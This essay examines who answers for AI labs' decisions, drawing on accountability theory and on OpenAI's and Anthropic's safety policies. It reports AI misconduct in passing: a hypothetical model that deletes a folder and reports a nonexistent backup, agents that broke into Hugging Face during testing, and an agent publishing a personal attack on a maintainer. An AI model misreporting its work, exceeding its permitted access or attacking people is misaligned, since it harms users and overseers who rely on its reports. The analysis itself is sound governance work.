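# Who is responsible for what AI labs decide: alignment researchers' critiques, the moral and structural readings, and the proposed remedies

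## What accountability and responsibility mean, and how many hands blur them

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff decide which models to release, which test results to act on and which contracts to sign, and those decisions affect people who have never dealt with the company. Critics of how the labs decide include alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. Several of them resigned in 2026. They complain that the labs have arranged their work so that hardly any decision can be traced to a person who must answer for it. Whether this failure is moral or structural is in dispute. The moral reading is that identifiable people did wrong and deserve blame, while the structural reading is that the same rules, incentives and competition would produce the same outcome whoever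 held the posts. The answer affects the remedy, because replacing people who behaved badly achieves little if their successors would face the same pressures and do the same thing.

People disagree partly because they use "responsible" and "accountable" to mean several different things. A hypothetical case helps to separate these meanings.

A lab is about to release a model that manages files on customers' computers. A tester discovers that in long sessions the model sometimes deletes a folder and then reports a backup that does not exist. She posts this in an internal channel that forty colleagues read. An engineer adds a filter, and the fault drops to 3 sessions in 1,000. Under the lab's release rule, a model passes if each known fault occurs in fewer than 5 sessions in 1,000. An employee who has since left wrote that rule two years earlier for a chatbot that could not delete anything. In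 his summary for the release committee, the safety lead gives the rate but leaves out what the fault does. The five committee members see that the rate is under the limit and approve the release. The chief executive signs, and a month later a dental clinic using the model loses its patient records.

### What it takes to be accountable

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, gave an influential definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed to keep it for one social relation, in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge what it hears, and the actor may face consequences.

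The actor can be a person or an organisation, and so can the forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court and need not be the actor's employer. The obligation may be informal, but an actor that is free to give any account it pleases has no obligation in this sense. An account addressed to nobody in particular is publicity, not accountability. Some scholars think that reporting and debate suffice, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums sometimes reward actors, and because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, may still obtain redress.

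Several things that pass for accountability fail this test. If the lab in the example published a frank report on the lost records, that would be transparency, which a forum needs but which does not create one. If the lab had consulted outside experts before the release, Bovens would class that as participation, because it feeds into a decision, whereas accountability comes after the fact (though an actor who expects hard questions may behave differently beforehand). The chief executive's power to give orders is control, which is wider than accountability because the chief executive can direct people without asking them to justify anything.

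Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum to which public bodies are accountable: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each asks for different information and applies different standards, so an organisation can satisfy one and fail another. An auditor might find the clinic's case in order because the lab followed its rule, while a court might ask why anyone thought the rule suitable. His scheme concerns public authorities and does not fully apply to a private company, which does not answer to a minister who in turn answers to parliament.

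In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read Bovens as asking four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They use moral philosophy to narrow the answers. People whose faulty actions contributed to a harm are candidates for the actor's role, and people who suffered it, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. On this view, the dental clinic has a claim to question the lab, regardless of the terms of service it accepted.

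### Four kinds of responsibility

Anyone or anything that contributed to an outcome has some causal responsibility for it. That includes the engineer, the safety lead, the committee, the chief executive, the receptionist who gave the model access to the folder, and the model itself. Blame requires a causal link because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she had no power to avoid. The link is often hard to trace where computers are involved, because an accident such as a plane crash seldom results from a single error.

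Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a job, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The tester did her job, which was to find and report faults. The safety lead was supposed to tell the committee what it needed to know, but he did not. The chief executive's duties cover the whole release, even if he never heard of the fault.

Moral responsibility makes someone a fitting target of praise or blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives the usual conditions: the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. If the safety lead understood the fault and left it out to protect the launch date, he meets these conditions. If he believed that the filter had made the fault harmless, his responsibility depends on whether he should have checked. The philosopher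 Gary Watson, whom Cooper and colleagues cite, distinguishes attributing an act to a person from the social side of blame, which is holding the person to a demand that others may properly make of them.

Legal responsibility, or liability, means being subject to a court's penalties or to a duty to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people often confuse it with responsibility in general, but it can exist where nobody is to blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for certain harms even if no one shows that it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this rule for a range of harms that many people produce together, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. They still distinguish liability from accountability, which means answering for the harm rather than compensating for it. For example, a lab that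 pays the clinic in return for silence has compensated it without answering for what happened.

### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to an organisation's decisions, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody, both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and willed, and to examine the excuses officials offer on each count.

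More people become involved in a decision over time. Bovens describes decrees that cross several desks, new committee members who follow what they take to be existing practice, and people who leave before anyone can see that their ideas did not work. An organisation's conduct then results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The release rule in the invented lab is an example of a fatherless tradition.

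A forum that faces an organisation of this kind has to choose whom to hold to account. It can address the organisation itself, though whether an organisation can be blamed is a separate question. It can address the person at the top, as is normal in politics, though that person may have done very little. It can hold any member answerable for everything, but Bovens objects that this treats a director who ordered secret accounts the same as a statistician who processed the figures. Or it can judge each member by his or her contribution. Bovens finds this last option the most morally adequate, but it takes the most work because the forum must reconstruct who did what.

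In his later article Thompson argues that investigators give up on this work too early. One remedy is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but an investigator may well find out who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Another is to accept ignorance as an excuse less often. Some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them, even if she cannot foresee which subordinate will make the mistake. If it is well known that summaries can leave out how severe a fault is, the committee members in the example have little excuse for knowing only a number.

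A forum that declines to look for individuals makes later reform harder. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately assigned no individual blame; one of its co-chairs explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Its report cited general failures, most prominently a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that anyone who wants to redesign the offices concerned needs to know who failed to share which information, and what else that person could have done, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

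Thompson concedes that after a forum has apportioned all the blame it can, the harm may still be larger than the sum of the shares. Others make the stronger claim that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and trace them mainly to a faulty method of analysis. If they are right, there usually are responsible individuals, and the difficulty is identifying them. The moral reading of the labs' conduct depends on something like this being true.

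### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in computing, and in 2022 she, Cooper and colleagues restated them for machine learning.

The first barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum found it at several levels. No one in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them. Machine learning adds to the problem because different groups may frame the task, choose the data, train the model, evaluate it and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many people. The 2022 article nevertheless treats tracing the resulting harms as a solvable technical problem.

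Bugs also blur responsibility. Programmers have long described errors as a natural hazard of any large system, and if an error is inevitable, nobody is at fault for it. Better tools can make an error avoidable, and failing to prevent it then becomes negligence. Machine learning has made it easier again to call errors inevitable, because a statistical method will always misclassify something, and many experts would consider that a feature of the method. The figure of 3 sessions in 1,000 is easy to excuse in this way.

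People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a causal part but intended nothing. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap where a machine causes a harm that nobody foresaw or controlled well enough to deserve blame. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects tumours with a promised accuracy of 94%. When it misses a patient's tumour, its developers can reply that it is performing as specified, as though nobody had chosen the margin of error. If the forum rejects that reply, the developers can call the missed tumour a bug, and if the forum rejects that too, they can go back to saying that the model meets its specification.

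The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm those products cause. Vendors of machine-learning systems have also refused independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Some makers of automated machines shift the blame to the human operator, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. Other writers call an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone".

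These barriers apply to the dispute about labs in different ways. The problem of many hands can arise without anyone intending it, but a company has to decide to disclaim liability. Blaming the computer may be either a strategy or honest confusion. The excuses can also be overcome. Researchers could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as statistically inevitable, but many tried to develop training methods that withstand biased data.

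### When everyone assumes that someone else will act

The problem of many hands arises when someone looks back and asks who did it. Diffusion of responsibility happens earlier, while people can still act, and each feels less obliged to because others could act too. The classic evidence comes from an experiment by two psychologists, prompted by press accounts of neighbours standing by during the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York.

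For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 59 women and 13 men from psychology courses at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom, supposedly with other students, about the problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and when his turn came again he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and find help, up to six minutes.

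| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports before the fit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who believed no one else was listening eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

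The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula to the reporting rates. If each of *n* onlookers helps with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. By the end of the fit, the victim would have been about equally likely to get help with one listener, two or five, but help would have come later in the larger group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while the calculated chance of help from five listeners was still zero.

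Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané judged that these students were still undecided, not indifferent. Personality tests did not predict who would respond quickly. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to them. These findings lend some support to the structural reading, since the situation changed what people did without their noticing. The support is limited because the conditions with the smallest and largest groups had 13 students each, all of them strangers who could not confer, while colleagues in a lab can talk to one another for months.

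Outside experiments, bystanders often help. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined surveillance footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten cases. People can still act when there are many witnesses, so someone who explains a lab's silence by diffusion of responsibility has to show that its staff were waiting for one another to act.

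### Accountability sinks

Accountability can also be lost when few people are involved in a decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a rule or process that settles a matter so that no person has to answer for the result.

One of his cases is from April 1999, when a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, without import papers. The airline could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could send them back. Airport staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder on the orders of the Dutch agriculture ministry. KLM's management later called the order unethical, but said that the employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it and that the company had made an "assessment mistake". Davies observes that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that workers with no authority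 to overrule a government would disobey it once the consequences looked grotesque enough. The staff could say they were following the ministry's order, and the ministry could say it was following a policy, which officials had apparently meant as a threat to make importers careful about paperwork.

People can follow a rule without evading responsibility. A pilot's checklist records lessons from past accidents, and a fixed procedure can protect people from an official's whims. A rule becomes an accountability sink when nobody has both the authority to depart from it and the duty to answer for its results.

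### The invented release again

Changing one fact at a time in the story of the file-managing model shows which fault each notion picks out.

Suppose the tester had sent her finding to one named colleague instead of a channel with forty readers. That colleague could not have assumed that someone else was dealing with it, so there would have been no diffusion of responsibility, but the release rule would still have allowed the model to be released.

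Suppose next that the rule had a current owner who could suspend it and was obliged to defend its results. The lab would no longer have a sink, because the clinic's complaint would reach a person who had to explain why a limit meant for a chatbot applied to a model that deletes files. But the harm would still have come from the combined work of the engineer, the safety lead, the committee and the chief executive, and an investigator would have to separate their contributions.

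If a single manager had done all of that work herself, there would be no problem of many hands, and everyone would know whom to blame. But she would not be accountable unless some board, regulator or court could demand her reasons and act on them. The company could also still call the deletion a bug, blame the model or point to its terms of service.

If the staff stay as they were but a regulator gains the power to summon, question and fine the lab, the company becomes accountable. Who knew what inside the company stays the same, and the regulator may never find out which of the people involved to question. The safety lead's omission is as blameworthy or excusable as before, depending on whether he knew, or should have known, what the fault could do.

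## How decisions are made inside AI labs, and where attribution fails

The lab in the invented example had one release rule and one committee. OpenAI has a longer written procedure, which it applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first of its models that OpenAI judged able to break into many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. It is clear who decided what at some points in that procedure, but not at others.

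### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

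OpenAI staff test the model and write reports for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group sends a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

In May OpenAI (2026) added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new rules in California and the European Union. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it publishes Risk Reports on its models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a say over outside reviews of those reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors.

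| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model (OpenAI) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board can reverse it | The public gets test results and OpenAI's reasoning, possibly with redactions; staff can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation |
| Changing the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board can reverse it | The public, when OpenAI publishes the new version |
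| Changing the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | The advisory group or any of several senior officers | The legal department determines which changes are needed; the text names no final approver | A committee of the parent's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversee material changes | The public, within 30 days of a material change |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The trust can withhold approval | The trust, which also receives regular briefings |

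Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can release a model without anyone else's consent. The board can reverse a decision, but the release does not have to wait for the board. The advisory group cannot delay a release either, because OpenAI specified that the group has no power to "filibuster" and that the chief executive can decide without it.

### Astra's path to release

OpenAI applies the procedure to a model it is about to deploy, or to a partly trained version if forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before deployment. By then, somebody has already decided to train a model of that size in that year. The framework has no step for that decision, although a Critical rating can interrupt the training later.

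The tests on Astra produced a judgement within days. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, and expert-led trials in which Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into complete break-ins.

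The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and gives no number. Under the framework, test scores are only indications, and the determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. There is good reason for this, since a fixed score soon becomes obsolete as models and testing methods improve, and in Astra's case OpenAI's judgement was cautious. But while anyone with the data can check whether a model passed a numerical limit, an outsider assessing a judgement needs to know who made it and what evidence they had. OpenAI wrote both posts as "we".

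The safeguards raise the same difficulty. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, what the company has done about each, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The advisory group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI's post gave no figure that Astra had to reach, so a reader cannot tell whether 91.5% was comfortably or barely enough. When the framework appeared in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and that the policy therefore "isn't much of a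 commitment".

The advisory group can influence decisions but has no authority to make them. The chief executive or his designate appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The 2025 framework does not name the members, as the news article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out at the time. If a release goes badly, the advisers can say they only gave advice, and the chief executive can say he relied on experts. Either reply might be fair, but to check, a forum would have to compare the recommendation with the decision, and the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the recommendation. Employees may request a summary of it, subject to limits on sensitive material.

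Under the framework, the chief executive or a designate accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision on whether to go ahead. But when OpenAI wrote on 1 September that "we believe" Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it didn't name the person who had accepted the risk or mention what the advisory group had recommended. It released the model two days later.

The board comes last, and its committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports and review decisions. How often it does so is hard to judge from outside. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording is looser than the 2025 text, which makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment the policy covers.

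### Which OpenAI decided

Authority is also divided among several legal entities. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The chief executive makes decisions on behalf of the corporation, but the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board. According to the foundation, the committee governs safety practices across the whole group. The foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the committee and made him a nonvoting observer on the corporation's board.

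California and Delaware attached conditions when they allowed OpenAI to adopt this structure. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions and considers one the most important: the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone when making safety and security decisions. So these directors have a legal duty concerning safety, but the specialist committee belongs to another board.

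The Frontier Governance Framework makes two more companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's code of practice. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee the risks for EU purposes. The section on the allocation of responsibility names no other people or posts and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for detail. The two policies also set different thresholds for harm. The newer one counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the older one sets the threshold at thousands of deaths.

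Additional boards can help, because an Irish director might ask a question that nobody in San Francisco had thought of. But after a harmful release, the chief executive, the corporation's directors, the foundation's committee and the Irish board could each truthfully say that another body had a part in the decision.

### Rules that change between decisions

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not include such a standard, and OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level.

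Astra reached that point while the update was still in progress. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, in which agents running on an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some larger training runs for future versions of Astra were held back longer. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large run, after putting in place what it called new safety and security requirements. It described many of the measures but did not say who wrote the requirements or who determined that they had been met.

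Attribution can be hard when the person who applies a rule can also change it, even though some changes, such as tightening a policy after an accident, are sensible. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on releases and on changes to the release rules, and the board can reverse either decision. Anyone trying to hold him to the policy would have to ask which version applied, and then why he had approved it.

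Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-known example of a rule that changed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined levels of capability and the protections each required. Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under a later version of the policy, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model already needed stronger safeguards that were not ready.

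Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Under the original promise, continuing without adequate protections would have been a breach, and a critic could have asked who at Anthropic committed it. Since February, continuing has been consistent with the policy if a rival is close behind, so a critic now has to object to the policy itself. The decision that needs explaining is the rewrite, which Anthropic made before it knew which model would test the new policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July. Its *Risk Report* (2026),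 published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement gives outsiders a useful public record, but the clause also lets OpenAI explain its decision partly by what another company did.

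### Decisions outside the release procedure

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and their break-in did not result from any decision to release a model. A procedure that focuses on releases can miss such harm, because training and testing carry their own risks and employees use the newest models for months before customers do.

The labs have partly closed this gap with formal steps that cover internal use. The 2025 Preparedness Framework already covered some agents that OpenAI used only internally, if they were a substantial advance in capability. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal models "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around its overseers. By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it went to customers.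 Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment and covers unreleased models. It also includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the company's risk assessment, which adds another contributor to a process that already has many. But outsiders still don't know who grants permission.

The pace of training is less tied to procedure. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic* reported that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, and was transferring dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring.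 The two reports may describe different parts of one announcement, but someone who read only the first would have a different idea of what Anthropic had decided from someone who read only the second.

Amodei said that the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic slowed down nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, which counts against the view that only a binding rule can make a lab wait. It also means that the timing was at Anthropic's discretion. A lab has good reason to explain publicly why it postponed training, but no such reason to explain why it brought training forward by six weeks, even though that decision may affect safety just as much.

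### "No One to Blame"

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further than most critics of the labs, arguing that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They call this constitutive unaccountability and contrast it with the four barriers Nissenbaum identified, which better standards or audits might remove. Their clearest case is an AI agent that a forum tries to treat as the guilty party. The agent cannot feel remorse or experience punishment, so no reform of the procedure would make it answerable.

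Their database search for works on AI that used "unaccountable" or related words returned 472 results, which they reduced to 14. They followed citations from these to a pool of 31 candidates and kept 15 papers. They then reread 27 interviews from one of their earlier projects: 13 with technical specialists, seven with lawyers and seven with people who study AI in its social setting. One team member coded all the transcripts, and the whole team met to discuss disagreements. From 315 passages in the papers and 248 in the interviews, they derived nine categories containing 20 themes.

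The right-hand column of the following table applies each category to a lab's decision to release a model.

| Category | Themes | In a lab's release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spread within an organisation; spread across organisations; chains of AI systems that train or create others; market power that shields a company | Spread within the organisation applies directly. Market power may matter too, since labs write many of their own rules |
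| Sanction incapacity | No legal personhood; no natural personhood; a flat assertion that the actor cannot be punished | Does not apply, because courts can reach companies and executives |
| Regulatory gap | Unclear or contested law; practitioners who do not know the standards | May apply, though California and the EU now have rules for these models |
| Systemic ambiguity | Opaque systems; outcomes that nobody can trace to a cause | Makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, but does not hide who approved it |
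| Moral incapacity | An AI system's lack of the capacities that moral responsibility presupposes | Does not apply to the people who decide |
| Temporal rationalisation | Systems too fast or complex for oversight; oversight that decays over time | Decay applies when staff leave and policies change |
| Accountability displacement | Shifting blame; deferring to the machine; treating it as a person; formal responsibility without authority | Shifting blame applies. Advisers may also take blame for decisions they could not make |
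| Ideological rationalisation | Describing AI as inevitable or beyond control | Applies if executives say that competition leaves them no choice |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Putting profit or speed before accountability | Applies to companies that compete to release models |

The title of Nguyen and colleagues' paper overstates what their framework implies for a lab. The conditions that make accountability truly impossible concern machines, but people make a lab's release decisions. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the conditions lie on a continuum. The spread of responsibility within one organisation is at the easy end, and they say the organisation can address it by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking who does what. Most of the others fall in the middle. For example, heavier penalties could counter the profit motive, but companies that benefit from the present arrangement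 will resist them.

The team tried the framework on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They concede that the count may be high partly because they chose such an autonomous system. They did not detect the other three conditions, including the priority of profit, which was missing because OpenClaw lacked the usual commercial pressures. That is the condition one would most want to examine in a lab. Their search also favoured papers that already treated AI as unaccountable, and the number of passages under each theme does not measure how common the problem is. The study provides a useful list of things to check, but it cannot show how often accountability fails in practice.

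The interviews suggested that the main bottleneck in companies is enforcing consequences once someone has diagnosed the failure.

### Unknown decision-makers and known ones

People complain in two different situations that nobody is responsible: when nobody knows who made the decision, and when everyone knows but that person faces no consequences.

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a popular piece of software and had rejected the agent's contribution. For more than a week nobody could identify the person who had set the agent running, so even a willing forum would have had nobody to question.

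By contrast, OpenAI's own policy gave the decision to release Astra to the chief executive, and if he delegated it, he chose the delegate. OpenAI could remove the remaining doubt about who decided by publishing that person's name. At least at OpenAI, then, the formal decision to release a model can be traced to a person, contrary to critics who say that hardly any decision at a lab can be.

They have a better case about everything that led up to it. Thompson's conditions for blame include knowledge, so a forum would need to find out what the chief executive had read, what the advisory group recommended, whether anybody objected, and who decided that the new training requirements were adequate. These smaller decisions determine what the chief executive sees, and holding him responsible for all of them would repeat the mistake of automatically blaming whoever is at the top. But he could hardly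 claim not to know about the main danger in releasing the company's first Critical model, because OpenAI had announced that danger publicly.

Much of this information probably exists. OpenAI has undertaken to document the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. The obstacle is then access, and a court or a regulator with the power to demand documents could overcome it. Voluntary arrangements give outsiders less. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its safety work from inside. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that one of them, Apollo Research, described. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. But it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may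 say so. Employees' recollections are often the best evidence of who pressed for a decision and who resisted, and these terms make such evidence difficult to use. (The assessors' task is to study models and safeguards, and nobody asked them to apportion blame.)

Even complete records would not produce consequences. The board can reverse a release, but that corrects the decision without penalising anyone. Employees can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report proves true. The framework does not specify who would take that action against the chief executive. The reporting process also would not cover a case where he followed every step but judged badly, because that is not a violation.

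AI labs are beginning to face consequences from outside. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The suit brings OpenAI before a forum that can question it and impose penalties, as Bovens's definition requires. But because the suit is against the company and blames its culture, California could win without establishing which people at OpenAI should have acted differently, which is what Thompson thought reformers need to know.

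## How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

In its suit, California blames OpenAI's culture, which leaves open whether employees wanted what the company did. In October 2025, VojtaKovarik, an alignment researcher with a background in mathematics and game theory, argued that an AI lab could accept a serious risk of human extinction even if virtually every employee would prefer that it didn't. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, disputes the natural assumption that because a company acts only through its employees, they want what it does.

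He offered this as an existence proof, to show that such a company is possible. He is sure that his mechanisms play some role in real labs, but he does not claim to know which matter most. He also allows that what goes on inside a lab may, overall, make it behave more responsibly.

### Bankruptcy and the end of the world

A company's shares would be worth nothing if it went bankrupt or if the world ended. A company that followed only its financial interests would therefore treat the two outcomes as equally bad.

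VojtaKovarik imagines a lab with only two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise does nothing. Option B is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. Everyone knows that option A benefits no one.

Suppose the company is worth 100 and its value is proportional to its market share. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90 under Option A and 80 under Option B, so it should take Option A. In general, it should prefer a probability *p* of destroying the world to the certain loss of a fraction *s* of its value whenever *p* is smaller than *s*. For everybody else, in a world of eight billion people, Option A means 800 million expected deaths and Option B means none.

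The calculation leaves out everything shareholders care about apart from their shares, including staying alive. It describes what a purely financial rule would recommend, but VojtaKovarik does not assume that real companies follow such a rule perfectly. He expects the pull towards profit to be stronger where there is more competition and more money at stake, and other forces, such as a company's stated mission, to counteract it.

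The employees, who would die too, would presumably choose Option B. A lab could win them over with money. Salaries already persuade people to work when they would rather stay at home, and a lab can also offer enormous sums and the chance to shape the future. But VojtaKovarik considers it morally questionable, to say the least, to accept money for gambling with the world, so bribery cannot explain how good people might go along with the gamble. His other mechanisms are meant to work on people who would refuse the bribe.

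Nobody has to design these mechanisms, because many come with the ordinary way of organising a business, and competition favours the companies that have them. *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*, an essay on the same puzzle, adds that a small company mostly reflects the vision of a few founders, who are often reasonable people, but becomes more bureaucratic and faces fiercer competition as it grows.

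### Fiduciary duty

Fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of those who run a company to act in its shareholders' interest. An executive who personally prefers Option B might choose Option A because she believes the law requires it.

VojtaKovarik doubts that this is the main cause. He isn't sure how the duty applies when a decision might harm the whole world, and he suspects that the threat of a lawsuit may mainly be a convenient excuse to avoid conflict. The duty also differs between companies. An OpenAI director who chose the riskier option for the shareholders' sake would break the condition that directors consider only the company's mission in safety decisions.

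### Selective hiring

A lab may also end up with employees who sincerely believe that Option A is acceptable. This can happen without anyone changing their mind after they arrive, if people who disagree never join.

Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so that the applicants are right on average. If only those who put the risk below 5% join the company, the staff's average estimate will be 2.5%, a quarter of the true risk, even though nobody has deceived them.

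The error would be hard to notice from inside the company. An employee who puts the risk at 4% is more worried than four-fifths of her colleagues but less worried than four-fifths of all the applicants were. If she takes her colleagues' views as evidence and moves her estimate towards theirs, it becomes less accurate. To correct the error, she would need to ask people who turned the job down.

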